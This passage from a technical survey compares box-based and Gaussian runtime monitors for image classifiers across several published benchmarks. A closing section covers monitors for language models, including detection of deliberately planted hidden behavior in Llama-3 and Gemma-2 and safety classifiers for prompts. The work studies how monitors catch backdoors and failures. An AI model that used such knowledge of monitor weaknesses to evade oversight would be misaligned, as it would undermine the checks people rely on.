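The false alarm rates in the table are hard to interpret because Hashemi and colleagues define the term in two incompatible ways. They call it the Type 1 error, which is the share of familiar inputs that the monitor rejects. But they also describe it as the number of wrongly marked inputs "out of all marked inputs", which is the share of alarms that are false.

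The share of alarms that are false can differ greatly from the share of familiar images that the monitor rejects. Suppose a network knows five of the ten digits, and the test contains 5,000 familiar and 5,000 unfamiliar images. If the monitor detects 80% of the unfamiliar images, it raises 4,000 correct alarms. If 9.8% of all alarms are false, there are about 435 false alarms, so the monitor rejects 8.7% of the familiar images. With the same two percentages, the monitor would reject 35% of the familiar images for a network that knows only two digits, and 2.2% for one that knows eight.

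The definition of false alarm rate also affects whether the comparison was fair. Suppose two monitors are tested on the same images, and 40% of each monitor's alarms are false. Monitor A catches 30% of the unfamiliar images and rejects 20% of the familiar ones, while monitor B catches 60% and rejects 40%. Their false alarm rates match under the second definition, but monitor B raises twice as many true alarms and twice as many false ones.

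There is evidence for both readings. The inventors set the threshold at a quantile of the votes for familiar inputs, which directly controls the share of familiar inputs rejected. But the false alarm scale for CIFAR-10 runs from 20% to 90%, which matches the share of random alarms that would be false with two and nine known classes, since the ten classes are equally large. If the comparison matched the monitors on the share of alarms that were false, part of the Gaussian monitor's clear win on CIFAR-10 may come from raising more alarms.

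### Unfamiliar inputs or wrong answers

Henzinger and colleagues counted every wrong prediction as an error the monitor should detect, while the 2021 contest counted only inputs from unknown classes. If cats are a known class and the network mistakes one for a dog, an alarm counts as correct in their paper but as a false alarm in the contest.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that the real purpose of a monitor is to catch wrong predictions. For a network f, they define the model scope as

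D_f = {x : f(x) is correct}

An ideal monitor raises an alarm exactly when the input x is out-of-model-scope, meaning that it lies outside D_f. This scope depends on the network, so two networks trained on the same images generally have different ideal monitors.

They argue that "out-of-distribution" has no clear boundary. When they brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in three steps, a ResNet-34's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. It is unclear at which step the images become out-of-distribution, but anyone with the correct labels can check which ones the network gets wrong.

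Even with a clear boundary, detecting unfamiliar inputs would be a different task from detecting errors. If a network correctly classifies a slightly brightened image of a truck, rejecting the image makes the system less available for no benefit. The network may also misclassify an ordinary test image, and a monitor that accepts the image because it is familiar misses the error.

### How much a perfect detector would miss

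Guérin and colleagues measured the second problem by simulating a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which is easy when the test data have labels. The familiar images came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. They paired each of these datasets with nine others: three with new classes, three with changes in brightness, sharpness or resolution, and three with images that an attack had altered to cause errors. Testing each pair on two networks, a DenseNet and a ResNet, gave 54 scenarios.

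The perfect detector caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors on new classes. It did worse on altered images and attacks, and it also rejected many altered images that the network had classified correctly.

This happens because the perfect detector misses the network's errors on familiar images. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of familiar images and images of new classes. A network with 73% accuracy on familiar images, typical for CIFAR-100 in these experiments, makes 27 errors for every 100 familiar images and 100 errors for every 100 new ones. The perfect detector catches 100 of these 127 errors, or 79%. If the network's accuracy is 93%, as on CIFAR-10, the detector catches 100 of 107 errors, or 93%.

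### The effect on the ranking

Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors. Two of them, the boxes and the Mahalanobis distance, used the last layer before classification, and the other four used the network's output scores. The ranking depended on the task. The boxes clearly had the highest detection rate for wrong predictions, but not for unfamiliar inputs.

A likely reason is that the box monitor, unlike the Mahalanobis monitor, uses the predicted class. If the network mistakes a cat for a dog, the box monitor accepts the cat's vector only if it falls inside a dog box, while the Mahalanobis monitor also accepts it if it is close to the cats' mean.

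A high detection rate does not make the boxes the best monitor, because a monitor that rejects every input also catches every error. The monitors were not compared at the same false alarm rate. The boxes had no threshold to adjust, while the other monitors used the threshold with the best F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the precision (the share of alarms that are correct). The test therefore shows that the two tasks can rank monitors differently, but not which monitor catches the most errors at a given false alarm rate.

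The same experiments support the practice of leaving out misclassified training images when building boxes. The ResNet-34 misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, but in a two-dimensional map of the activation vectors these were often outliers that stretched the boxes considerably. For a monitor with one box per class, leaving them out raised the average detection rate for errors from 75% to 77%. The average precision stayed at 68%, although a statistical test across the scenarios found a slight decline. The gain is small, but it adds no computation when the system is running.

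Later work has adopted this way of testing. Dario and colleagues define the scope as the inputs on which a network is acceptably accurate, which also suits tasks such as locating a runway, where an answer can be slightly off. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) also recommend judging monitors by the errors they catch. Because a monitor may catch errors of one kind and miss those of another, they say designers should still test it separately on new classes, bad weather, attacks and any other threat a safety analysis identifies.

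### Choosing a threshold without seeing the threat

A comparison that picks the best threshold on the test data gives every monitor information that its user would not have. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, examined how much this information is worth. They used the same datasets, networks and threats as the 54 scenarios, with four monitors, among them a box monitor with three boxes and the Mahalanobis distance. For each monitor, they chose thresholds using

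- familiar images only,
- familiar images and examples of the threat in the test,
- familiar images and examples of eight other threats,
- familiar images and examples of all nine threats.

Adding only the threat in the test worked best. Examples of eight other threats were not a good substitute. When the designer doesn't know the threat, Dang and colleagues recommend using familiar images alone and choosing the threshold with the highest value of

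√(detection rate × share of correct predictions accepted)

This measure is zero for a monitor that rejects everything, but F1 can be high. If 90% of the images used to set the threshold are errors, rejecting all of them gives a precision of 90%, a detection rate of 100% and an F1 of 95%. In 116 of 864 runs, choosing the threshold by F1 led to a monitor that rejected every test image.

Dang and colleagues pooled the four monitors in their statistical tests, so their results do not show whether boxes or densities work better. The results do suggest that both kinds of monitor will perform worse in use than in experiments where researchers chose the threshold using examples of the threat.

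### Combining boxes and bell curves

In 2024, Hashemi and colleagues tested their combined monitor, which fits bell curves to each cluster, only on images that the network misclassified, whether familiar, unfamiliar or altered. The CIFAR-10 network had six convolutional layers and a last hidden layer of 64 neurons, and the traffic-sign network had the same small design as in 2021. They set each threshold so that 90% of the correctly classified familiar images that were not used to fit the monitor passed without an alarm.

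The table gives the share of misclassified familiar images that each monitor caught. The first two rows and the joint Gaussians use the pre-activations of the last hidden layer, while the 2021 set-up uses the activations of the preceding layer.

| Monitor | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Per-neuron Gaussians, three clusters | 21.7% | 49.9% |
| Per-neuron Gaussians, no clusters | 5.2% | 21.7% |
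| Per-neuron Gaussians, 2021 set-up | 10.8% | 41.1% |
| Joint Gaussian, no clusters | 24.2% | not reported |
| Joint Gaussian, three clusters | 16.2% | not reported |

Clustering improved the per-neuron monitor considerably on both datasets. The combined monitor also did better than the 2021 set-up on all ten other CIFAR-10 test sets, by 9 to 21 percentage points. On traffic signs, its advantage ranged from zero for changes in contrast to 15 points for changes in lighting.

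The CIFAR-10 figures are still low. A monitor that raised alarms at random on 10% of all inputs would catch 10% of the errors. The 2021 set-up was barely above this, and the unclustered monitor on the last hidden layer was below it.

But the real false alarm rate may have been less than 10%, because votes are whole numbers. Suppose 4% of correctly classified images get fewer than 57 votes and 13% get fewer than 58. To let at least 90% pass, the threshold has to be 57, which rejects only 4%. Catching 5.2% of errors would then be slightly better than chance. If clustering changed how the votes were distributed, the monitors in the table may also have had different false alarm rates, which could explain part of the gap between 5.2% and 21.7%.

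A joint Gaussian has a continuous score, so its false alarm rate can be set much more precisely. Without clusters, it caught slightly more misclassified CIFAR-10 images than the combined monitor, and it also caught more on five of the other ten test sets. It caught 57% of the traffic signs shown to the CIFAR-10 network, compared with 39% for the combined monitor, but only 16% of images with salt-and-pepper noise, compared with 26%. The combined monitor improves on its direct predecessor but has no clear advantage over the older Mahalanobis method.

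Hashemi and colleagues also tried monitoring only the neurons that most influenced the predicted class's score. To measure a neuron's influence on a class, they took the absolute rate at which the class's score changed with the neuron's value and summed it over many known images.

| Neurons monitored | Misclassified CIFAR-10 images caught | Errors on images with salt-and-pepper noise caught |
|---|---|---|
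| 64 | 21.7% | 26.2% |
| 48 | 17.7% | 12.4% |
| 32 | 20.1% | 17.4% |
| 16 | 19.6% | 22.9% |

Monitoring 16 neurons worked almost as well as monitoring all 64. Using 48 worked worse than using 16, which is odd because the larger group includes the smaller one. Whole-number thresholds may also explain this, because they can give each row a different actual false alarm rate.

Hashemi and colleagues left the box monitor out of these tests because the Gaussian monitor had done at least as well in the 2021 comparison. But that comparison concerned unknown classes, and Guérin and colleagues had found that boxes look stronger when the task is to catch errors. So the 2024 results show that the box monitor's clustering step helps the Gaussian monitor, but not that the Gaussian monitor catches more errors than the box monitor.

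### A benchmark without the Gaussian monitor

Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), who did not help invent the box monitor, judged it much less favourably in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*. They built 79 test sets from CIFAR-10 and German and Belgian traffic signs, covering new classes, noise, severely corrupted images, changed conditions and attacks. The classifier was a LeNet, an early, simple design, with 128 neurons in its last hidden layer. They compared the box monitor with ALOOC, which tries to reconstruct the input image, and ODIN, which uses adjusted confidence values, but did not test a Gaussian monitor.

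Their main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 if a monitor is always right, 0 if it does no better than chance and −1 if it is always wrong. These are the box monitor's results on new classes:

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | MCC | False alarm rate | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German signs | Belgian signs | 0.23 | 61% | 11% |
| CIFAR-10 | German signs | 0.11 | 72% | 16% |
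| German signs | CIFAR-10 | 0.15 | 79% | 9% |

The box monitor's MCC was slightly below zero on attacks and between 0 and 0.09 on rotated, snowy and foggy images. The other two monitors also did poorly overall, and the differences between the three were not statistically significant. False alarms also harmed the whole system. On familiar traffic signs, the LeNet alone had an MCC of 0.96, which fell to 0.64 when the box monitor cancelled suspicious answers. On CIFAR-10, the MCC fell from 0.74 to 0.61.

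These figures provide little evidence about the original box monitor, which checks every neuron in a layer, because Ferreira and colleagues reduced the activation vectors to two dimensions before drawing the boxes.

The high false alarm rates are also hard to attribute to the method itself. By the earlier rank argument, five two-dimensional boxes around 5,000 CIFAR-10 images should reject roughly 0.4% of new familiar images if these behave like the training images, but the measured rates were 72% or more. For German signs, the rate varied between 61% and 100% across tests. Whether a monitor rejects a familiar image can't depend on which unfamiliar images are in the same test, so either the settings or the sample of familiar images must have changed. The benchmark therefore shows how badly a box monitor can perform when people other than its developers use it, but it is weak evidence about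 box monitors in general.

### Monitizer

A later paper, *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024), presents a tool that tunes and compares 19 monitors, including both of these. Křetínský and Mohr, who co-wrote the paper, had also helped to invent the Gaussian monitor. In one test, the tool used random search to tune each monitor on an MNIST network. The goal was to catch as many CIFAR-10 photographs as possible while accepting at least 70% of familiar digits.

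| Test images | Rejected by the box monitor | Rejected by the Gaussian monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar digits | 9% | 29% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0% | 99% |
| House numbers | 2% | 93% |
| Clothing | 1% | 91% |
| Japanese characters | 1% | 91% |
| Inverted digits | 0% | 100% |
| Digits with Gaussian noise | 9% | 29% |
| Blurred digits | 10% | 20% |

The Gaussian monitor's lead is less overwhelming than it looks, because it also raised three times as many false alarms. Monitizer's documentation, *Implemented Monitors*, partly explains the difference in false alarms. Monitizer can adjust the layers and vote thresholds for the Gaussian monitor, but only the layers and the clustering threshold τ for the box monitor. It therefore cannot shrink or enlarge the finished boxes to use up the permitted false alarms.

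A monitor that raised alarms at random would reject the same share of every dataset, so each monitor's rejection rate on familiar digits serves as its baseline. The Gaussian monitor's baseline was 29%. It rejected far more than 29% of photographs, house numbers, clothing and inverted digits, exactly 29% of noisy digits, and less than 29% of blurred ones. The box monitor's baseline was 9%, and it rejected no more than that on nearly every set, so its alarms carried almost no useful information in this experiment. This contrasts sharply with the good results on digits in the original paper, and suggests that the random search found poor settings or that this network's layers are poorly suited to boxes.

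The ranking also changed with the inputs the monitors were tuned to catch. When Azeem and colleagues tuned them to catch Japanese characters instead of photographs, the box monitor did better than the others on noisy and altered digits, except inverted ones. On CIFAR-10, the box monitor ran out of memory and gave no result.

Monitizer also reports AUROCs, but not for boxes, which had no single threshold to vary. The Gaussian monitor's AUROC was 6% for photographs, 0% for inverted digits and 48% for noisy digits. The sign of the score is probably reversed in the AUROC table, which would make the correct figures 94%, 100% and 52%. As printed, the figures mean that the monitor nearly always scores a photograph as more normal than a digit, yet the tuned version of the same monitor caught 99% of the photographs and all of the inverted digits. The table also includes the entropy of the softmax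 output and the largest softmax value, which should rank images in nearly the same order. Their AUROCs for photographs are 22% and 78%, which add up to 100%, as they would if one of the signs were reversed.

The figures for the Mahalanobis distance are unreliable for a different reason. On photographs, its AUROC was 100% when the program ran on a GPU and 46% when it ran on a CPU. Azeem and colleagues traced this to rounding differences of about a millionth, which drastically changed the estimated covariance matrix. A designer who uses a joint Gaussian should therefore check that its results are stable.

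### How far the evidence goes

Of these studies, only the one from 2021 compared box and per-neuron Gaussian monitors at supposedly equal false alarm rates, and the inventors of the Gaussian monitor ran it. Their result is plausible for small classifiers facing new classes. A monitor that counts neurons with typical activations can probably match boxes with hand-picked settings, and may do better on CIFAR-10, but the size of any advantage is uncertain because the definition of false alarms is unclear. None of these studies compares how well the two monitors detect wrong predictions at the same false alarm rate. The networks were also small or trained on tiny images, mostly 32 pixels wide, so the results may not carry over to the larger networks that many perception systems use.

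## Boxes with graded scores on larger benchmarks

In March 2026, Yahiaoui and colleagues introduced Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring, which replaces the yes-or-no output of earlier box monitors with a score for how badly an input fits the boxes. They tested it on the OpenOOD benchmark, where many density monitors already had published results, including some on ImageNet photographs.

### Counting and measuring broken limits

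The method has two basic scores. One counts the values outside their limits and the other adds up how far outside they are:

count(v, k) = min over the boxes of class k of (number of i with vᵢ < lᵢ or vᵢ > uᵢ)

distance(v, k) = min over the boxes of class k of Σᵢ max(lᵢ − vᵢ, vᵢ − uᵢ, 0)

Here k is normally the class the network predicts. Suppose this class has two boxes on three neurons, A = [0, 2] × [1, 3] × [0, 1] and B = [4, 6] × [0, 2] × [2, 5].

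| New vector | Limits of A broken | Limits of B broken | Count | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 0.5) | none | 2, by 4.5 in total | 0 | 0 |
| (2.5, 3.2, 0.5) | 2, by 0.7 in total | 3, by 4.2 in total | 2 | 0.7 |
| (2, 2, 9) | 1, by 8 | 2, by 6 in total | 1 | 6 |

The original monitor would reject the last two vectors without ranking them. By count, (2.5, 3.2, 0.5) is the more unusual of the two, but (2, 2, 9) is much more unusual by distance because of its third neuron. The nearest box can also depend on the score used. The vector (2, 2, 9) breaks fewer of A's limits than B's, but it is closer to B.

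With the count, a box monitor can tolerate a few unusual values. The 2021 contest included no such box monitor. The count is similar to the votes in the per-neuron Gaussian monitor, but its limits are the smallest and largest values in a cluster rather than two standard deviations from a mean. Every vector inside a box still scores 0.

Yahiaoui and colleagues also offer a version that doesn't rely on the predicted class alone. It averages either score over all classes, using the network's softmax outputs pₖ as weights:

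average score(v) = Σₖ pₖ · score(v, k)

Suppose an input breaks 2 limits for the predicted class and 20 for every other class. If the network is 95% confident, the average is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 20 = 2.9. If it is 60% confident, the average is 9.2. The activation vector fits the predicted class equally well in both cases, so the difference comes only from the network's confidence.

### Boxes for convolutional layers

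A convolutional layer applies each filter at every position in the image, producing a grid of values called a channel. Limiting the value at every grid position would require very many limits, and an object in an unusual place could break many of them. Yahiaoui and colleagues therefore summarize each channel's pre-activations by three numbers: the share of positions with a positive value, the lowest value and the highest value. For a grid with the values −1, 0.5, 2 and −3, these are 0.5, −3 and 2. Rearranging the values within the grid doesn't change the summary.

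The monitor also includes the penultimate layer's activation vector. The last two convolutional layers of a ResNet18 have 512 channels each, so monitoring them with the penultimate layer gives 2 × 3 × 512 + 512 = 3,584 values. The method divides each layer's vector of lowest values by its length, and does the same with the highest values and the penultimate vector. The shares of positive positions already lie between 0 and 1.

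K-means would work poorly on thousands of values, so the method clusters the images in a smaller space and builds the boxes in the full one. For convolutional networks, it compares images only by their shares of positive positions, summing the absolute differences. It then clusters the images by complete linkage and draws a box around all the monitored values of each cluster. A class with n retained training images gets about √n boxes, so a CIFAR-10 class with 5,000 images gets 70 boxes, averaging about 71 images each.

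Boxes this small need a graded score, because they would be useless with a yes-or-no rule. By the earlier rank argument, a new value falls outside the range of 71 similar ones with a probability of up to 2/72, or 2.8%, so a familiar image would break roughly 100 of the 3,584 ranges in a given box. This estimate is rough because the same images determine the clusters and the limits. A CIFAR-100 class has 500 images and gets 22 boxes of about 23 images each, so the corresponding probability is up to 8.3%.

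The choice of clustering space mattered little. Using the penultimate vectors instead changed the AUROC by at most 1.4 points on the CIFAR benchmarks.

### Results on OpenOOD

The table gives average AUROCs in percent for ResNet18 networks on CIFAR and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K. The coverage figures come from Liu and colleagues. The other figures come from Yahiaoui and colleagues, who left Liu and colleagues' histogram method out of their comparison. ViM combines the network's class scores with a measure of how far the activation vector departs from the main directions of the training vectors. SCALE rescales the activations before the network computes its class scores.

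| Method | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-100 far | CIFAR-100 near | ImageNet far | ImageNet near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box count, predicted class | 94.5 | 90.7 | 88.0 | 77.5 | 91.8 | 75.5 |
| Box count, averaged over classes | 94.5 | 90.7 | 88.7 | 80.0 | 95.1 | 78.6 |
| Nearest neighbor | 93.0 | 90.6 | 82.4 | 80.2 | 90.2 | 71.1 |
| RMDS | 92.2 | 89.8 | 82.9 | 80.2 | 86.4 | 77.0 |
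| Mahalanobis | 89.7 | 84.2 | 69.4 | 58.7 | 74.3 | 55.4 |
| Neuron activation coverage | 94.6 | 90.9 | 87.0 | – | 95.3 | – |
| ViM | 93.5 | 88.7 | 81.7 | 75.0 | 92.7 | 72.1 |
| SCALE | 86.4 | 84.8 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 96.5 | 81.4 |
| Softmax confidence | 90.7 | 88.0 | 77.8 | 80.3 | 85.2 | 76.0 |

On far-OOD inputs, the plain box count beats nearest neighbor, RMDS and the Mahalanobis distance on all three datasets. This advantage mostly disappears on near-OOD inputs. The count matches nearest neighbor on CIFAR-10 and trails both nearest neighbor and RMDS by 2.7 points on CIFAR-100. SCALE scores highest on ImageNet but does much worse than the boxes on CIFAR-10.

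The results on ImageNet-200, a 200-class version of ImageNet, are less favorable to the plain count. The count scored 91.5% on far-OOD inputs, compared with 93.2% for nearest neighbor, and 79.9% on near-OOD inputs, compared with 82.6% for RMDS. Averaging over classes raised the box scores to 94.8% and 83.6%, ahead of both competitors.

The far-OOD averages also hide large differences between test sets. These are the AUROCs for networks trained on CIFAR-100:

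| Method | Digits | House numbers | Textures | Scenery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box count, predicted class | 88.2 | 91.7 | 92.5 | 79.7 |
| Neuron activation coverage | 93.2 | 92.4 | 89.3 | 73.1 |
| Nearest neighbor | 82.4 | 84.2 | 83.7 | 79.4 |
| RMDS | 79.7 | 84.9 | 83.7 | 83.4 |

Boxes and coverage, which both use several layers, do much better on digits, house numbers and textures. On photographs of scenery, the boxes only match nearest neighbor, and RMDS beats them all. A benchmark with more scenery and fewer digits would therefore have had a different winner.

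### How much the shape contributes

The boxes in these tables use more layers than the nearest-neighbor and Mahalanobis monitors, which check only the penultimate layer. Yahiaoui and colleagues measured the effect of the extra layers by adding them one at a time.

| Layers in the boxes | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-100 far | CIFAR-100 near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penultimate only | 92.5 | 90.0 | 83.5 | 79.6 |
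| Plus the last convolutional layer | 92.9 | 90.3 | 84.7 | 77.7 |
| Plus the last two (default) | 94.5 | 90.7 | 88.0 | 77.5 |
| Plus the last three | 95.2 | 90.8 | 90.0 | 77.1 |
| Plus the last four | 95.5 | 90.7 | 89.9 | 76.2 |

Boxes that use only the penultimate layer score within about a point of nearest neighbor and RMDS in all four columns. Their far-OOD lead over nearest neighbor on CIFAR-10 therefore depends on the extra layers. On CIFAR-100, the default boxes lead nearest neighbor by 5.6 points, and the extra layers account for 4.5 of those points. But these layers worsen near-OOD detection on CIFAR-100. Yahiaoui and colleagues suggest that near-OOD images share edges, colors and other small-scale patterns with the training images, so earlier layers mostly add noise.

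The channel summaries show the same conflict. Boxes built only on the share of positive positions reached 95.8% on far-OOD inputs for CIFAR-10, better than the default combination, but only 72.1% on near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-100. These experiments used the benchmark's test sets, so the results may have influenced the choice of default. But Yahiaoui and colleagues did not tune the method on OpenOOD's separate validation data, and in most columns the default is not the best setting.

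Even with one layer, boxes beat the ordinary Mahalanobis distance by 14 points on far-OOD inputs for CIFAR-100. But the boxes use vectors scaled to length 1, while the Mahalanobis monitor uses unscaled ones. Müller and Hein tested this scaling on a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100, with a mixture of near- and far-OOD test sets. At the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, scaling cut the share of unfamiliar images the Mahalanobis monitor accepted from 79.5% to 72.9%. Nearest neighbor, which also scales its vectors, accepted 76.6%. The boxes' lead over the ordinary Mahalanobis distance is therefore weak evidence that a box is a better shape than an ellipsoid.

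More layers don't help every density method either. An ensemble that combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers had an AUROC of 73.9% on far-OOD inputs for CIFAR-10, compared with 89.7% for the single-layer version. The ensemble scored 99.2% on handwritten digits but only 52.5% on scenery, which is close to chance.

### What the classifier's confidence adds

Averaging over classes made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, where the network's predictions are rarely split between classes. On ImageNet-1K, it raised AUROC by 3.3 points for far-OOD inputs and 3.1 points for near-OOD inputs. Yahiaoui and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of classes, which makes a single predicted class less reliable.

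A density monitor could average its scores in the same way, so the gain, though useful, isn't evidence about boxes in particular. On near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-100, averaging raised the count's result from 77.5% to 80.0%. Softmax confidence, which the classifier already provides, reached a slightly higher 80.3% without boxes, so the boxes added nothing here. On ImageNet, the averaged score beat softmax confidence by 9.9 points on far-OOD inputs and 2.6 on near-OOD inputs, so the boxes clearly contributed.

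### The closest density counterpart

Neuron activation coverage is the most informative density method to compare with the boxes. Like them, it treats each neuron separately and combines several layers, but it uses a histogram instead of an interval. On CIFAR-10, the two methods' far-OOD scores of 94.5% and 94.6% differ by less than the variation between training runs. The boxes are 1.7 points ahead on CIFAR-100 when they average over classes, and coverage is 0.2 points ahead on ImageNet.

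Much of coverage's success also comes from using extra layers. On far-OOD inputs for CIFAR-100, it scored 58.4% with only the last group of layers and 87.0% when the three earlier groups were added. But on ImageNet, it reached 94.6% with the last group alone.

That ImageNet result also depends on the gradient factor in coverage, which reflects both the neuron's influence on the class scores and the network's confidence. With raw activations, the AUROC fell to 89.4%. Including only the neuron's influence gave 88.9%, and including only the confidence gave 89.5%, so the improvement required both. The gradient is therefore another way for an activation monitor to use the classifier's output.

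Coverage also benefited from unfamiliar images, because Liu and colleagues followed OpenOOD's procedure and chose the settings using a validation set that included them. For ImageNet, these images came from OpenImage-O, the same collection as one of the three far-OOD test sets, although the test excluded the validation images. When they monitored only the last group of layers on CIFAR-10, raising one setting, the steepness α, from 100 to 1,000 reduced the AUROC from 93.2% to 54.7%. None of the box ablations produced a drop that large, which is a practical advantage for boxes when the designer has no good examples of unfamiliar inputs.

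### Transformers

Yahiaoui and colleagues tested boxes on two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, which cut an image into patches and process them together. Both were trained on ImageNet-1K. The clusters and the boxes both used the output of the last encoder block, so the boxes could not benefit from using several layers. The last two rows come from Liu and colleagues and from Rabinowitz and colleagues, whose method GHOST fits a bell curve to each neuron for each class.

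| Method | ViT far | ViT near | Swin far | Swin near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box count, predicted class | 90.5 | 82.0 | 90.8 | 81.3 |
| Box count, averaged over classes | 92.0 | 82.3 | 93.0 | 83.0 |
| Nearest neighbor | 90.8 | 74.1 | 89.4 | 71.6 |
| RMDS | 92.6 | 80.1 | 92.3 | 78.3 |
| Mahalanobis | 92.6 | 79.0 | 91.5 | 75.2 |
| ViM | 92.8 | 77.0 | 93.2 | 75.2 |
| Neuron activation coverage | 93.2 | – | – | – |
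| GHOST | 90.8 | 80.8 | 91.1 | 85.0 |

The ViT and Swin results are better evidence for the box shape than the ResNet results. Without averaging over classes, the box count beat RMDS on near-OOD inputs by 1.9 points for ViT and 3.0 for Swin, but trailed it on far-OOD inputs by 2.1 and 1.6 points. On CIFAR-100, boxes instead did better on far-OOD inputs and worse on near-OOD ones, so they don't consistently suit one kind of unfamiliar input.

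GHOST's published near-OOD score for Swin-T is 2 points higher than that of the averaged count, so a simple density model can match or beat boxes even on near-OOD inputs. Like the averaged box score, GHOST uses the classifier's output as well as the activations. Yahiaoui and colleagues describe their method as by far the best for near-OOD detection on transformers, which is true among the methods in their table.

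GHOST's success seems to depend on how well the bell curves fit. It did worse on DenseNet-121, where 8% of the values, taken class by class, did not follow a bell curve according to a statistical test. Rabinowitz and colleagues consider this result consistent with the weaker performance.

SCALE has no published results for these transformers, and success on a ResNet may not carry over to them. ASH, an earlier method that also changes the activations, had a far-OOD AUROC of 95.7% with the ResNet-50 but only 51.6% with ViT-B/16, which is hardly better than chance.

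### Better densities

Müller and Hein applied their scaled Mahalanobis distance to 44 networks trained on ImageNet. They set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images and report the average share of unfamiliar images that were also accepted. Scaling reduced this share from 42.5% to 34.9% for the Mahalanobis distance and from 41.8% to 38.9% for RMDS. ViM, the best method that doesn't use a Mahalanobis distance, accepted 41.9%.

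The improvement was large for some networks and absent for others. For a ResNet-50 trained to pull images of the same class together, the share fell from 95.5% to 44.5%. For an ordinary ResNet-50, it rose slightly, from 49.5% to 52.0%. These figures show that the Mahalanobis row in the box tables understates what a Gaussian can achieve on many networks. They can't show whether the improved Mahalanobis distance beats boxes, because most of the 44 networks are newer or larger than those in the box experiments and the average mixes near- and far-OOD test sets.

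Scaling also fixed failures on artificial images such as noise and single-color pictures. For one Swin network, the ordinary Mahalanobis monitor accepted more than a tenth of the images in 10 of 17 such test sets, while the scaled version did so in none. Plain pictures tend to produce short activation vectors, which count as normal under the ordinary distance.

More flexible Gaussian models have had mixed results. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) tested hierarchical mixtures, in which each class has its own covariance matrix but shares statistical information with the others. On CIFAR-10, full covariance matrices gave the best near- and far-OOD detection. On ImageNet-1K they did surprisingly poorly, probably because the vectors had many dimensions. A model with diagonal matrices was best there for near-OOD inputs. Diagonal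 matrices leave out the correlations between entries, much as a single box does.

Flows are harder to rank than boxes. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* built its flow on the OpenOOD software, but the paper concerns medical images, so its results should not be ranked with the box scores.

### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair comparison would use the same trained network, layers, channel summaries, scaling and clusters for the box and the density. It would also use the classifier's probabilities in the same way for both, or not at all, and choose the settings for both without unfamiliar images. The published tables do not meet these conditions. Yahiaoui and colleagues took the competitors' figures from earlier papers and the OpenOOD leaderboard instead of rerunning the methods.

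Copying figures can also mix results from incompatible experiments. On far-OOD inputs for CIFAR-10, SCALE's three listed scores average 95.1%, but its overall average is 86.4%. If the overall average covers four test sets, the score on the missing one, handwritten digits, would have to be only about 60%. More likely, the overall average and the separate scores come from different experiments.

One suitable baseline is the 2024 monitor by Hashemi and colleagues, which fits a Gaussian to each neuron within each cluster and counts the atypical values. If a neuron's values are Gaussian, the extremes of 71 values typically lie about 2.4 standard deviations from the mean, so the box limits for CIFAR-10 would be close to the two standard deviations that the Gaussian monitor uses. With clusters this small, the two counting methods should give similar results unless the values are far from Gaussian,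 as they often are after ReLU. Comparing the two would isolate the effect of using extremes instead of standard deviations.

### Monitors for language models

Language models pose a similar problem to convolutional layers. Each layer produces an activation vector for every token (a word or part of a word), so a monitor has to combine these vectors or check them separately. *AP-OOD* (2026) criticizes the common method of averaging them and fitting a Gaussian to the averages, because very different texts can have the same average. For example, a neuron's mean is 5 whether its values on two tokens are 4 and 6 or 0 and 10. Recording the lowest and highest values, as the box method does for image positions, would distinguish the two cases.

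*VLA-FAIL* (2026) monitors models that control robots from images and instructions. Instead of averaging the tokens, it computes a Mahalanobis distance for each token position and uses the largest squared distance as its score. This worked better than a single distance for all the tokens together. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) monitors a model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. It averages the tokens and applies the ordinary Mahalanobis distance to these two classes.

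The choice of layer also matters. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) found the clearest signs of deliberately planted hidden behavior in the middle layers of Llama-3 but in late layers of Gemma-2, so its monitor covers all layers. It measures how the last token's vector changes from each layer to the next, then divides each entry's deviation from its mean by that entry's standard deviation. This scaling is important because the clearest anomalies appeared in entries that normally vary little. The distance score for boxes lacks this scaling, so a small but very unusual shift may barely affect it. The count of broken limits gives each one the same weight.

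Boxes can also work on language models, as the earlier experiments with medical questions showed. But those experiments used different models and a different task from the ones used to test these Gaussian monitors, so they don't show which approach is better.

Unfamiliarity may also be the wrong thing to measure. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) includes the Mahalanobis distance and RMDS among its methods, and advises reading them as signs of familiarity rather than of confidence in an answer, since a model can answer an ordinary question falsely. Guérin and colleagues found the same mismatch between unfamiliar images and wrong predictions.

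*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tries to narrow the gap by fitting its monitor only to successful runs of a language-model agent, much as misclassified images are left out when building boxes. A run's distance from these successful runs was a usable sign of failure. The monitor also predicts the step at which a run went wrong, but the labeled steps tended to be near the end, so a simple guess based on position could do well without using activations.

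## Running cost, updating and use in object detectors

A monitor usually runs on the same computer as the network it checks, and it may have to run for years while cameras and surroundings change. Its memory use, its speed and how hard it is to correct therefore matter as well as its detection rate.

### Storage and computation

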